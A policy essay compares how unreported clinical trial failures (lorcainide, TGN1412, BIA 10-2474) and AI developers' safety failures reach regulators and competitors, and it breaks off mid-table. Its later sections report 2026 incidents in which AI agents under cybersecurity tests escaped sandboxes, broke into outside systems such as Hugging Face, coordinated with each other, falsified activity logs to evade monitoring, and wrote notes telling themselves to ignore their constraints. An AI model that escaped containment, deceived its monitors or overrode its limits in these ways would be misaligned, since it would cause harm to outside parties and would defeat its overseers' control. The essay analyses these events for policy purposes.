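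An audit also doesn't show who would have acted on a missing result. To estimate how much work others duplicated because of it, researchers would have to find later trials of similar products and learn what their sponsors already knew. Krieger found that companies abandon projects after a technologically similar rival drops out, which suggests that some would respond. But we can't infer from this how many of the thousands of overdue trials contain information a competitor could use.

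Even perfect compliance would leave a lot of duplication. In Akcigit and Liu's drug example, the stronger firm takes about 15 months on average to discover that a line of research is a dead end. If its rival found out first and posted the result a year later, the stronger firm would already have done about 54% of the work it would have duplicated under permanent secrecy.

### The argument for commercial confidentiality

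Companies can object that fuller release would help their competitors too much. A detailed trial report may show how a company chose the dose, selected patients and measured the benefit, all of which cost money to work out. If rivals could use this information for free, each company would have less reason to run the trial first, which is the free-riding problem of the benchmark model.

Regulators already accept part of the argument for confidentiality. ClinicalTrials.gov does not disclose whether a trial is part of an application for a new drug, and the FDA blacks out parts of its rejection letters to protect intellectual property. In the EU, sponsors can remove confidential material from trial documents, and Citeline's *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* describes some documents with whole pages blacked out.

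The argument for secrecy is much stronger for a company's methods than for the fact that a drug failed. A company can publish a summary of how many patients improved or became ill without explaining how to make the product. Free-riding is also less of a concern when the first firm to succeed takes the prize, as in Akcigit and Liu's race. Much of the benefit of hiding a dead end comes from letting a rival waste time on it. In their drug example, that benefit to the weaker firm is far smaller than the two firms' combined loss from secrecy. The company has a better case if the failed compound reveals something about a related one it is still developing, but a temporary delay would usually protect that information.

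Patients also have a claim on the results. DeVito and colleagues describe non-reporting as a breach of researchers' ethical obligations to the people who took part. Someone considering a later trial of a similar drug has an even more direct interest, since knowing about an earlier failure might change their decision to enrol.

The EMA publishes clinical data that companies submit when they apply to market a medicine, partly, it says, to avoid duplicate trials. This helps least when a company abandons a compound early, because the company never submits an application for it.

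## Clinical cases in which an unreported result was followed by further harm

Studying individual cases is necessary to trace the harm that missing results may have caused, because registry audits only count those results. The best documented case concerns the heart drug lorcainide. Two later disasters in early tests on healthy volunteers, in London in 2006 and Rennes in 2016, also led to demands for disclosure, although it is less clear that an earlier report would have prevented either.

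### Lorcainide

In the 1970s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats often preceded death after a heart attack, and many reasoned that suppressing the irregular beats with a drug would save lives. In 1980 a British team gave lorcainide to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. *The effect of lorcainide on arrhythmias and survival* (Cowley, Skene and colleagues, 1993) eventually reported that lorcainide suppressed the irregular beats, but that nine of the patients who took it died, compared with one on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, which re-examined the figures, gives a probability of about 1% that chance alone would produce such a difference.

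The investigators knew about the deaths but did not worry much, because they had designed the trial to measure heart rhythm and had expected an overall death rate of about 10%. They also followed the usual rule that an unplanned finding is only a hypothesis for a later study. *The Lancet* rejected their paper, and then two or three cardiology journals did too. The manufacturer dropped lorcainide for commercial reasons, and the team moved on to clot-dissolving drugs. Thirteen years after the trial, someone happened to remember the study during a coffee break. Leading journals again rejected the paper, which was published only after the investigators added "publication bias" to the title.

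*Reporting bias in medical research* states that doctors widely prescribed drugs of the same class throughout the 1980s, although researchers had published doubts about their benefit as early as 1983. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) then tested encainide and flecainide, two of the drugs most closely related to lorcainide, in heart-attack survivors. Its investigators stopped both drugs early because too many patients were dying. The deaths after an average of ten months were as follows.

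| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

In CAST, there was one extra death for about every 21 patients treated. CAST's first report appeared in 1989, and the lorcainide paper came out four years later, too late to serve as a warning. Cowley and colleagues wrote that if they had published earlier, their trial "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead".

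In 1988 a review of 14 trials of lidocaine, an older drug used for the same purpose as lorcainide, found that it raised the odds of early death by about a third. The margin of uncertainty ran from a 2% reduction to a 95% increase, so the drug might still have been harmless. By a rough calculation, adding the ten deaths from the lorcainide trial would have raised the estimated increase to about 50% and moved the whole range above zero. A sceptic could have refused to combine results from two different drugs, but a reader in 1988 would have had more reason for alarm.

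Doctors might not have acted on the lorcainide data even if they had seen them. Chalmers (2015) points out that reviews in the late 1980s had already shown, without those data, that such drugs were likely to be lethal, and that doctors went on using and testing them. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a different explanation, by the philosopher Bennett Holman, who blames manufacturers' financial interests for distorting the research as a whole. If he is right, publishing one more small trial might have changed little.

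The AllTrials campaign told the inquiry behind the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Research integrity* (2018) that an estimated 100,000 Americans died because doctors kept prescribing drugs of this class while the lorcainide result was unpublished. That figure estimates the deaths the drugs caused, and only an unknown, possibly small, share of them was due to the missing paper.

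The lorcainide case also fits Akcigit and Liu's model badly, because nobody gained from a rival's ignorance. The investigators wanted to publish their results, but the journals would not publish them.

### TGN1412

The start-up TeGenero developed TGN1412, an antibody that stimulated immune cells. On 13 March 2006, the contract research company Parexel gave it to humans for the first time, at its unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London. Six healthy volunteers received the antibody and two received a placebo. *New England journal report describes unique features of adverse reactions* (Mayor, 2006) summarises the treating doctors' findings that all six given the antibody had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of the infusion, followed by multiple organ failure.

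According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first volunteer received the antibody at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. No one had concealed a result, but the other five volunteers were dosed before anyone could know how the first would react. A longer gap would probably have spared most of them from harm.

The people who approved the trial knew of the danger. An immunologist, writing on TeGenero's notepaper, told the ethics committee that the risk of such a reaction was low but could not be completely excluded. Neither the committee nor the British medicines regulator's medical assessor questioned the short gaps between volunteers. *TGN1412*, a later review, adds that the antibody had caused a low-level release of inflammatory substances in monkeys and that this should have prompted more caution.

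The government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* quotes the group's finding that the laboratory and animal studies "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", although they had met the regulations. After six months' work, British government scientists reproduced the reaction in human cells in a laboratory. The evidence TeGenero lacked was largely the result of an experiment that nobody had yet run.

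Duff's group nevertheless complained in its interim report that developers had no access to information about earlier trials that had stopped for safety reasons, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. The group hoped that sharing data would prevent duplicated trials. The third recommendation in its final report asked developers, funders and regulators to speed up the collection of unpublished pre-clinical results that bear on human safety, with an open-access database as the ultimate goal.

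Such a database might at least have corrected the general impression of the risk. Two days after the infusions, interviewees on British radio said that serious reactions in first human tests were reassuringly rare. The Royal Statistical Society notes that this record came mainly from chemical drugs, while the regulator counted only 40 first human studies of antibodies that it had approved since May 2004. Even if none of those 40 had produced a serious reaction, that result would still have been consistent, at the usual 5% level, with serious reactions in one of every 14 such studies.

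News of the failure reached other developers at once, but the details came in stages. On 5 April the regulator released the trial's protocol and its own assessment, with some of the biological reasoning blanked out as confidential. The treating doctors' full account appeared online in August, and Duff's group had withheld some of the volunteers' data to avoid pre-empting it. Meanwhile, the regulator identified six higher-risk first-in-human studies that had not yet begun, and the sponsors of all six agreed to suspend them.

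### BIA 10-2474

The drug in the Rennes trial, BIA 10-2474, came from the Portuguese company Bial and blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down the body's own cannabis-like substances. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg without apparent problems, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. In January 2016, six others took 50 mg a day for five days. The review reports severe neurological effects in all six and one death. The British Pharmacological Society's *Improve early access to data from catastrophic clinical trials*, written within weeks of the event, reported at least five injured.

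Knowing more about rivals' results would not have warned the developers of BIA 10-2474. Several other companies had tested drugs that inhibit the same enzyme, FAAH, and people tolerated them well, so the enzyme looked like a safe target. Researchers now suspect that BIA 10-2474 caused harm by acting on something else in the body.

Secrecy mattered more after the death than before it. The British Pharmacological Society objected that European rules treated data from early human experiments as commercially sensitive and allowed companies to withhold them. It asked for the immediate release of the protocol, the full technical file on the drug and the test records for the batch given to the volunteers. It contrasted this secrecy with aviation, where companies share information about accidents and near-misses.

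Other developers needed those documents to judge whether the fault lay in Bial's compound or in the whole approach. The FDA halted all trials of FAAH inhibitors. *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279* reports that Janssen's trial of such a drug for social anxiety was paused from January to December 2016, then resumed and was completed. The pause was partly sensible caution. But a rival that learns only that a similar drug has killed someone may, like Akcigit and Liu's weaker firm, abandon a good line of research without good reason, and fuller data would help it decide sooner.

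### When everyone can read the results

Researchers also repeat trials whose results have already been published. In 2005 Fergusson and colleagues combined 64 trials of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery, adding them one at a time to see when the answer became clear. *The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses* recounts that it was clear after the twelfth trial, in 1992. The other 52 trials investigated a question that published results had already answered.

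*Redundant trials can be prevented* describes an earlier and larger case involving streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. A 1992 analysis by Lau and colleagues found that by 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that the drug reduced deaths. Another 25 trials then enrolled 34,542 patients and hardly changed the estimate of its effect. If half of those patients received a placebo or no treatment, about 17,000 people went without a drug that the existing evidence already favoured.

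Both examples look a little worse in hindsight than they were. Recalculating the combined result after every trial gives several chances to reach statistical significance by luck, so a cautious doctor in 1973 could reasonably have wanted confirmation. The aprotinin trials also left open whether the drug affected the risk of death. A later trial, BART, found that patients given aprotinin were about 50% more likely to die than patients given alternative drugs, with a margin of uncertainty from 6% to 122%. Earlier reviews of the small trials had found no such danger, and some had suggested that aprotinin saved lives. More research on the drug was therefore worthwhile, but dozens of small trials of bleeding were the wrong kind. Doctors had made the same mistake with drugs related to lorcainide when they took steadier heartbeats as proof of benefit.

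Concealment can't explain repetition on this scale, because the earlier trials were available to anyone who looked. Disclosure is still useful, because a company has much less reason to repeat a failure it knows about than a success. Aprotinin and streptokinase appeared to work, and people have reasons to repeat a success, such as persuading colleagues or testing the treatment in their own hospitals. Doctors can also persist with a treatment after a published failure, as they did with the heart-rhythm drugs, but they were already prescribing those drugs and believed in the theory behind them. Secrecy probably explains a small part of the repetition among drugs in general use. It may explain much more in early development, where a company often has no way to look up what a rival found.

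### Why these disasters cannot give a rate

We can't estimate from these cases how often an unreported result leads to harm. People remember lorcainide, TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474 because volunteers or patients died or nearly died. Even if all three disasters had followed from an unreported warning, we would still need to know how many such warnings there were. Three disasters from 300 unreported warnings would be a rate of 1%, while three from 30,000 would be 0.01%.

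The list of disasters is also incomplete. The lorcainide trial is known only because someone mentioned it over coffee, and when a result never surfaces, the harm that follows looks like bad luck. To measure the effect of concealment, researchers would need a complete list of early trials. They would then have to identify the trials that found a serious danger and compare what happened to later volunteers depending on whether the finding was published.

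Two studies measured how often trial results went unpublished. *Inadequate Dissemination of Phase I Trials* followed drug trials that half of France's ethics committees had approved in 1994. Investigators completed Phase 1 trials more often than later ones but made the results public far less often. *Non-Publication Is Common among Phase 1, Single-Center, Not Prospectively Registered* found a similar pattern in Dutch trials approved in 2007, although researchers had published 73% of the Phase 3 trials, the large final tests, by early 2016. Neither study examined what other developers did without the missing results. Serious harm to healthy volunteers is rare, so most of the unpublished Phase 1 trials probably contain no safety warning.

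### Reforms to early trials

The changes that followed TGN1412 dealt mainly with how to run a first human test. From May 2006, the British regulator sought outside expert advice before approving a first human test of an antibody or any other new kind of drug aimed at the immune system. It also set up a voluntary accreditation scheme for companies that run Phase 1 trials, and in 2007 the EMA issued a guideline on reducing the risks, according to the law firm Leigh Day.

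There was less progress on sharing results. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* states that the European agency adopted the Duff group's 22 recommendations, but ten years later, after the death in Rennes, the British Pharmacological Society was still quoting the third, which concerns sharing, as a goal.

Britain tightened registration in 2013, when its Health Research Authority made ethical approval conditional on registering a trial before it recruits anyone. A sponsor can ask to postpone registration for commercial reasons, but the authority expects immediate registration if the trial stops early for safety reasons. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported that a 2017 audit found no entry on any public register for 32% of 599 approved studies. Four of the researchers who had not answered the auditors were responsible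 for Phase 1 drug trials. Further inquiry showed that one of these trials was already on the American register, two were about to be registered and one had never started, which again looks more like neglect than concealment.

Competitors can learn of a danger from a trial register only if the results are posted. In Europe, results have often been posted late or not at all, and American law still exempts Phase 1 trials from reporting results, even when the trials injure volunteers.

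## What AI developers report about failures, and who can read it

Auditors can count missing clinical trial results because public registers list the trials. No comparable register lists the tests that AI developers run on their own systems, so nobody knows what share of the failures stays private. But outsiders can find out which failures a developer must report and whether those reports reach competitors.

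What developers report, and who can read it, depends largely on the type of information. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. An alignment failure is behaviour the developer did not intend, such as a model evading the software that monitors it. Security breaches include the theft of a model and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. Developers also try safety methods that turn out not to work, the nearest equivalent to a dead end in drug research. No reporting law in California, New York or the European Union is designed to cover these failed methods.

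Developers can also inform each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| Type of information | Public | Regulators | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | A summary when the model is released | A fuller report in the EU; confidential summaries on in-house models in California | The public summary, and whatever Forum members share |
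| Alignment failures | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | Those that meet a legal threshold | What the public sees; Forum members may share signs of dangerous autonomy |
| Security breaches | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | Those that meet a legal threshold | Forum members may share jailbreaks and threats |
| Failed safety methods | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | No specific duty | Mostly what the public sees |

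### Reports published with a new model

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and the tests they ran on it. California has required part of this disclosure since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

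Competitors can read these summaries, but a summary need not explain how the developer ran the tests or which safeguards it tried and rejected. Developers may also remove trade secrets and information that would weaken security if published. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

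The duty to publish begins only when a developer releases a model. A developer that abandons a model because it behaved dangerously in testing need not publish anything about it, much as a drug company in the United States need not report a failed Phase 1 trial. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential.

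According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must give the European Commission's AI Office a full report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to publish a summary of this report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive material.

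The best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies against 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. The average score was 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average in 2024 was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had changed both the indicators and the list of companies.

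We can learn little about concealed failures from the index. A company could raise its score by describing its training data in detail while publishing nothing about a safety method that failed. The index's researchers also have no list of unpublished tests to check companies' disclosures against, whereas the researchers who studied antidepressants could compare journal articles with the FDA's files.

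### Incidents that developers must report to governments

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if someone is killed or injured as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

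Only the last can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. Like California's, its incident reports must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

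| Rule | Incidents covered | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The four kinds above | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| California | Those that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
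| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | AI Office |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |

New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the two run from different points. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the governor's memo on the agreed wording, in which the 72 hours run from the developer's own determination. Under that wording, a developer that investigated for a month before reaching a conclusion would still have three days to report.

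California law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: nobody was killed or injured, and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

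The second reason is doubtful, because the law's exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack. Some of the agents also falsified parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The deception would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and under the law the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

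A developer that fails to report also risks little. San Francisco Public Press reports that legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per event, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Competitors learn almost nothing even about an incident that meets the reporting threshold. California exempts the reports from public records requests, although officials may pass them to legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the emergency office to produce a yearly report from 2027. This report will combine the incidents and remove names and anything that would compromise a trade secret or a developer's security. If the office reviewed an incident just after one yearly report, other developers would wait almost a year for a version that might be too general to act on.

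The situation in Europe is similar. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, states that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the July break-in. But the EU does not require developers to routinely share what they learn from an incident, nor does it require an independent investigation. The AI Office can therefore learn of a danger without other developers finding out about it.

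California may lower its reporting threshold. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in. In November, a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended widening reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) adds that developers would have to report losses of control like the one in July.

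These changes would mainly inform the state. GovAI also asks regulators to make sure that lessons reach the rest of the industry. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a similar proposal for a small international pilot in which countries would agree on types of incident and exchange information about them. He cited aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

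### What developers tell each other

Of these arrangements, only the Frontier Model Forum's agreement is mainly meant to inform competitors. All the Forum's members signed it in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists what they may share: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only to make AI safer or more secure.

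Sharing is voluntary and confidential, and has no deadline. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged jailbreaks and safety protocols and had used them to improve their models' security. It gave no figures for each company's contributions, and nobody outside the Forum can check the claim. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the institute's safety index of AI companies, had already said that the details of how the agreement was used were unclear.

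The agreement is better suited to sharing jailbreaks than failed research. The same jailbreak prompt may work on several companies' models, so each company can use a competitor's warning immediately. A safety method that failed in training does not clearly belong to any of the three categories, although members may use what they receive for safety research. Developers outside the Forum, including xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies, so far get nothing from the agreement. The Forum plans to try sharing with some non-members.

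### What outside evaluators may reveal

An outside evaluator could disclose failures that a developer would rather keep quiet, but only if the developer grants access and allows publication. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the July break-in. Mission Local reports that they could examine only an 18-day period, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Competitors can therefore learn a good deal from the published account about how the agents behaved, but much less about which safeguards failed.

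Evaluators also depend on developers for future work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Newsom's panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators instead of letting companies choose their own.

Two California laws from September 2026 create a framework for independent audits, a public register of auditors, and standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But SB 53 does not require developers to hire an auditor, and the panel was still recommending compulsory audits in November. Even compulsory audits would help competitors only if the auditors published their findings.

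### Failures that developers chose to publish

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, apparently because they avoided answering when uncertain. Both companies tested models already on sale, so a determined competitor could have found many of the same faults. The exercise revealed much less about failures that the companies had seen and corrected before release.

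In March 2025, Google DeepMind published a negative result on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. Its researchers had spent considerable effort on the method. They tested whether these parts would help detect harmful requests, including requests unlike those used to build the detector. A much simpler detector worked better, and the team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Other laboratories could take this into account before investing in the same approach, though the result did not show that sparse autoencoders were useless for every purpose.

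DeepMind also had less reason to keep its results secret than the firms in Akcigit and Liu's race. A competitor that stopped working on sparse autoencoders would save time but would not obviously take customers from Google. Companies may guard their results more closely when a safety method also makes a product more reliable or cheaper to run.

OpenAI has since promised to publish more of its alignment failures. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes the company's framework for investigating and disclosing them. OpenAI introduced it in September 2026 with six reports. In one, an unreleased research model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal constraints. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since the model had hurt nobody and was not on sale. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so the six reports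 could cover most of its serious failures or a small fraction of them.

### Why developers withhold information

The most persuasive reason for secrecy is that criminals could use a working jailbreak or a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon. The Forum plans to use members' shared information to develop safety tools that would be too sensitive for general release. The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep technical details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from a competitor that can store them securely and needs to fix the same flaw. A developer can also report publicly that a safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it.

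Commercial secrecy is harder to judge from outside. A failed test may reveal how a company trains its models or what it plans to sell, and SB 53 protects that information. CalMatters (2025) says that AI companies commonly cite trade secrets to avoid sharing information about their models. Developers must normally publish their reasons for a redaction, but readers cannot check whether the missing passage contains a valuable method or an embarrassing result.

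The Forum also warns that companies share less when they fear penalties or lawsuits. The European Commission has tried to reassure them that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which doubts whether this will hold in practice. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements that would give developers some legal protection if they reported early and candidly. This protection would have to be limited, or a company could use a prompt report to escape responsibility for serious negligence.

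Competition law also complicates sharing, because regulators may suspect rivals that exchange private information of coordinating their business decisions. To address this, the Forum has legal safeguards and narrow limits on what members may share, and its members have exchanged information under these rules since 2025. Competition law may still discourage companies from discussing a failed line of research if doing so would reveal which products they plan to build.

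The sharpest disagreement is over near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, although it notes that experts had not agreed on a definition. GovAI wants the law to require developers to report near misses, including those during training and testing. The Forum prefers voluntary sharing for less serious events. It argues that broad duties would overwhelm regulators with unimportant reports, and that short deadlines would force developers to report before they understood what had happened. It also fears that companies would share less with each other if sharing created a duty to inform the government.

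The objection to short deadlines is the weaker part of this argument, because SB 53 already lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so the first one need not explain the cause. The concern about volume is more serious, and a regulator would need enough expert staff to sort the reports. But the industry funds the Forum, and voluntary disclosure has already missed at least one significant case. In September 2026, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents took over a German website. The company had not disclosed it. The Forum's members may have heard about the incident earlier, but a developer outside the Forum would have had to wait for the news report.

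## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI broke into outsiders' computer systems during tests. The breaches were similar, and the companies disclosed them one at a time over about two months. The dates give little support to the idea that some developers repeated a failure because a rival had kept quiet about it.

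Most of the breaches happened in cybersecurity tests. In these tests, the tester switches off some of the agent's usual safeguards to see what it can do. The tester then asks it to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Nothing outside the simulation should be at risk.

The two outside testers discussed here are Irregular, a Tel Aviv startup with roughly 45 employees, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British government. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes Irregular as one of a small group of firms that test models before release.

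### When each company knew and whom it told

A dash in the table means no date is available. The last column lists other cybersecurity tests that went ahead before the public knew.

| Whose agents, and what they reached | When | Developer knew | Told victims | Told public | Other tests in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: outside systems | January | August | By September | September | Irregular's for Google, Meta and OpenAI; AISI's |
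| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Irregular's for Google, Meta and OpenAI; AISI's |
| Google: three companies' systems | May | Late July | – | September | Anthropic's, until 23 July; AISI's |
| Meta: one company | Probably May | Late July | – | 5 August | Anthropic's, until 23 July; AISI's |
| OpenAI: one website | Probably May | 29 July | By 4 August | 4 August | Anthropic's, until 23 July; AISI's |
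| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June | – | 10 September | – | – |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Anthropic's |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: outside accounts and services, during AISI's test | From 25 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | – | 4 August | – |

The May dates are the least certain. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, places all the incidents in Irregular's tests in May, but Anthropic dates its own to January and April onwards. Neither OpenAI nor Meta dated its test when it disclosed its breach. Constantin also reports that Google confirmed its breaches in September, when Bloomberg published a story about them.

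Less is known about when the companies told governments. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal roughly three months after the event. The delay was concealment only if OpenAI's staff had known for much of that time. The same question applies to the German website that OpenAI's agents took over in May.

### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure, but did not say whose system it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff began investigating on 19 July after an alert about activity inside the company's network, and on 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI (2026) told the public the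 next day.

OpenAI was therefore quick to disclose the attack once it understood what had happened. It had been slow to understand the warnings. In its technical report of August, OpenAI lists several:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test, and those on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
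- On 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service.

OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and told the software's maker about the flaw. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the messages between agents.

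OpenAI repeated its own failure within days, although its staff had much of the evidence. It had done little about the May and June events itself, which is a reason to doubt that a rival would have acted on a report of them.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provide some outside evidence about the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes what they learned in six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the shared message board between 7 and 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the 18-day period they investigated began on 26 June, so we have only OpenAI's word for what its staff knew in May.

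### One contractor and four developers

Irregular ran the tests behind the Google and Meta breaches, OpenAI's breach of a website, and all four of Anthropic's known incidents outside AISI's test. Its test environment was connected to the internet, although the instructions stated that the models had no access. In one exercise, Irregular gave the fictional target company the name of a real website, and models from several clients attacked the site.

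The fault came to light after OpenAI's announcement of a different matter on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own past tests, as *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day when it saw signs of internet access, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it told Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

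Irregular then told its other clients. OpenAI (2026) says in its post of 4 August that it heard on 29 July that its models had also attacked a real website. It learned of this failure through a rival and a contractor they shared, eight days after disclosing another. Irregular also told OpenAI that other developers had had related incidents.

Irregular was less forthcoming in public. When Meta disclosed its breach, an Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already reported (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Two days later Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had waited for public comments from all relevant customers.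 The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates that statement to 14 August, but Google did not comment publicly until September. Irregular may not have considered Google relevant to the exercise it was describing, but a reader would have assumed that every affected developer had come forward.

Irregular traced the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic's first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

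Google's delay of about seven weeks probably did not cause another breach of this kind. Irregular says it had warned the developers concerned and fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July. The delay mainly affected the public and legislators, who thought throughout August that three of Irregular's clients were involved when there were four.

### Did silence lead to repetition?

To show that concealment caused a developer to repeat another's failure, we must establish that the first developer knew of its failure before the second test, that it did not tell the second tester, and that the second tester would have acted on the information. The next table applies these three conditions to the four most plausible pairs of events.

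| Earlier failure | Later test | Knew in time | Did not tell | Second tester would have acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
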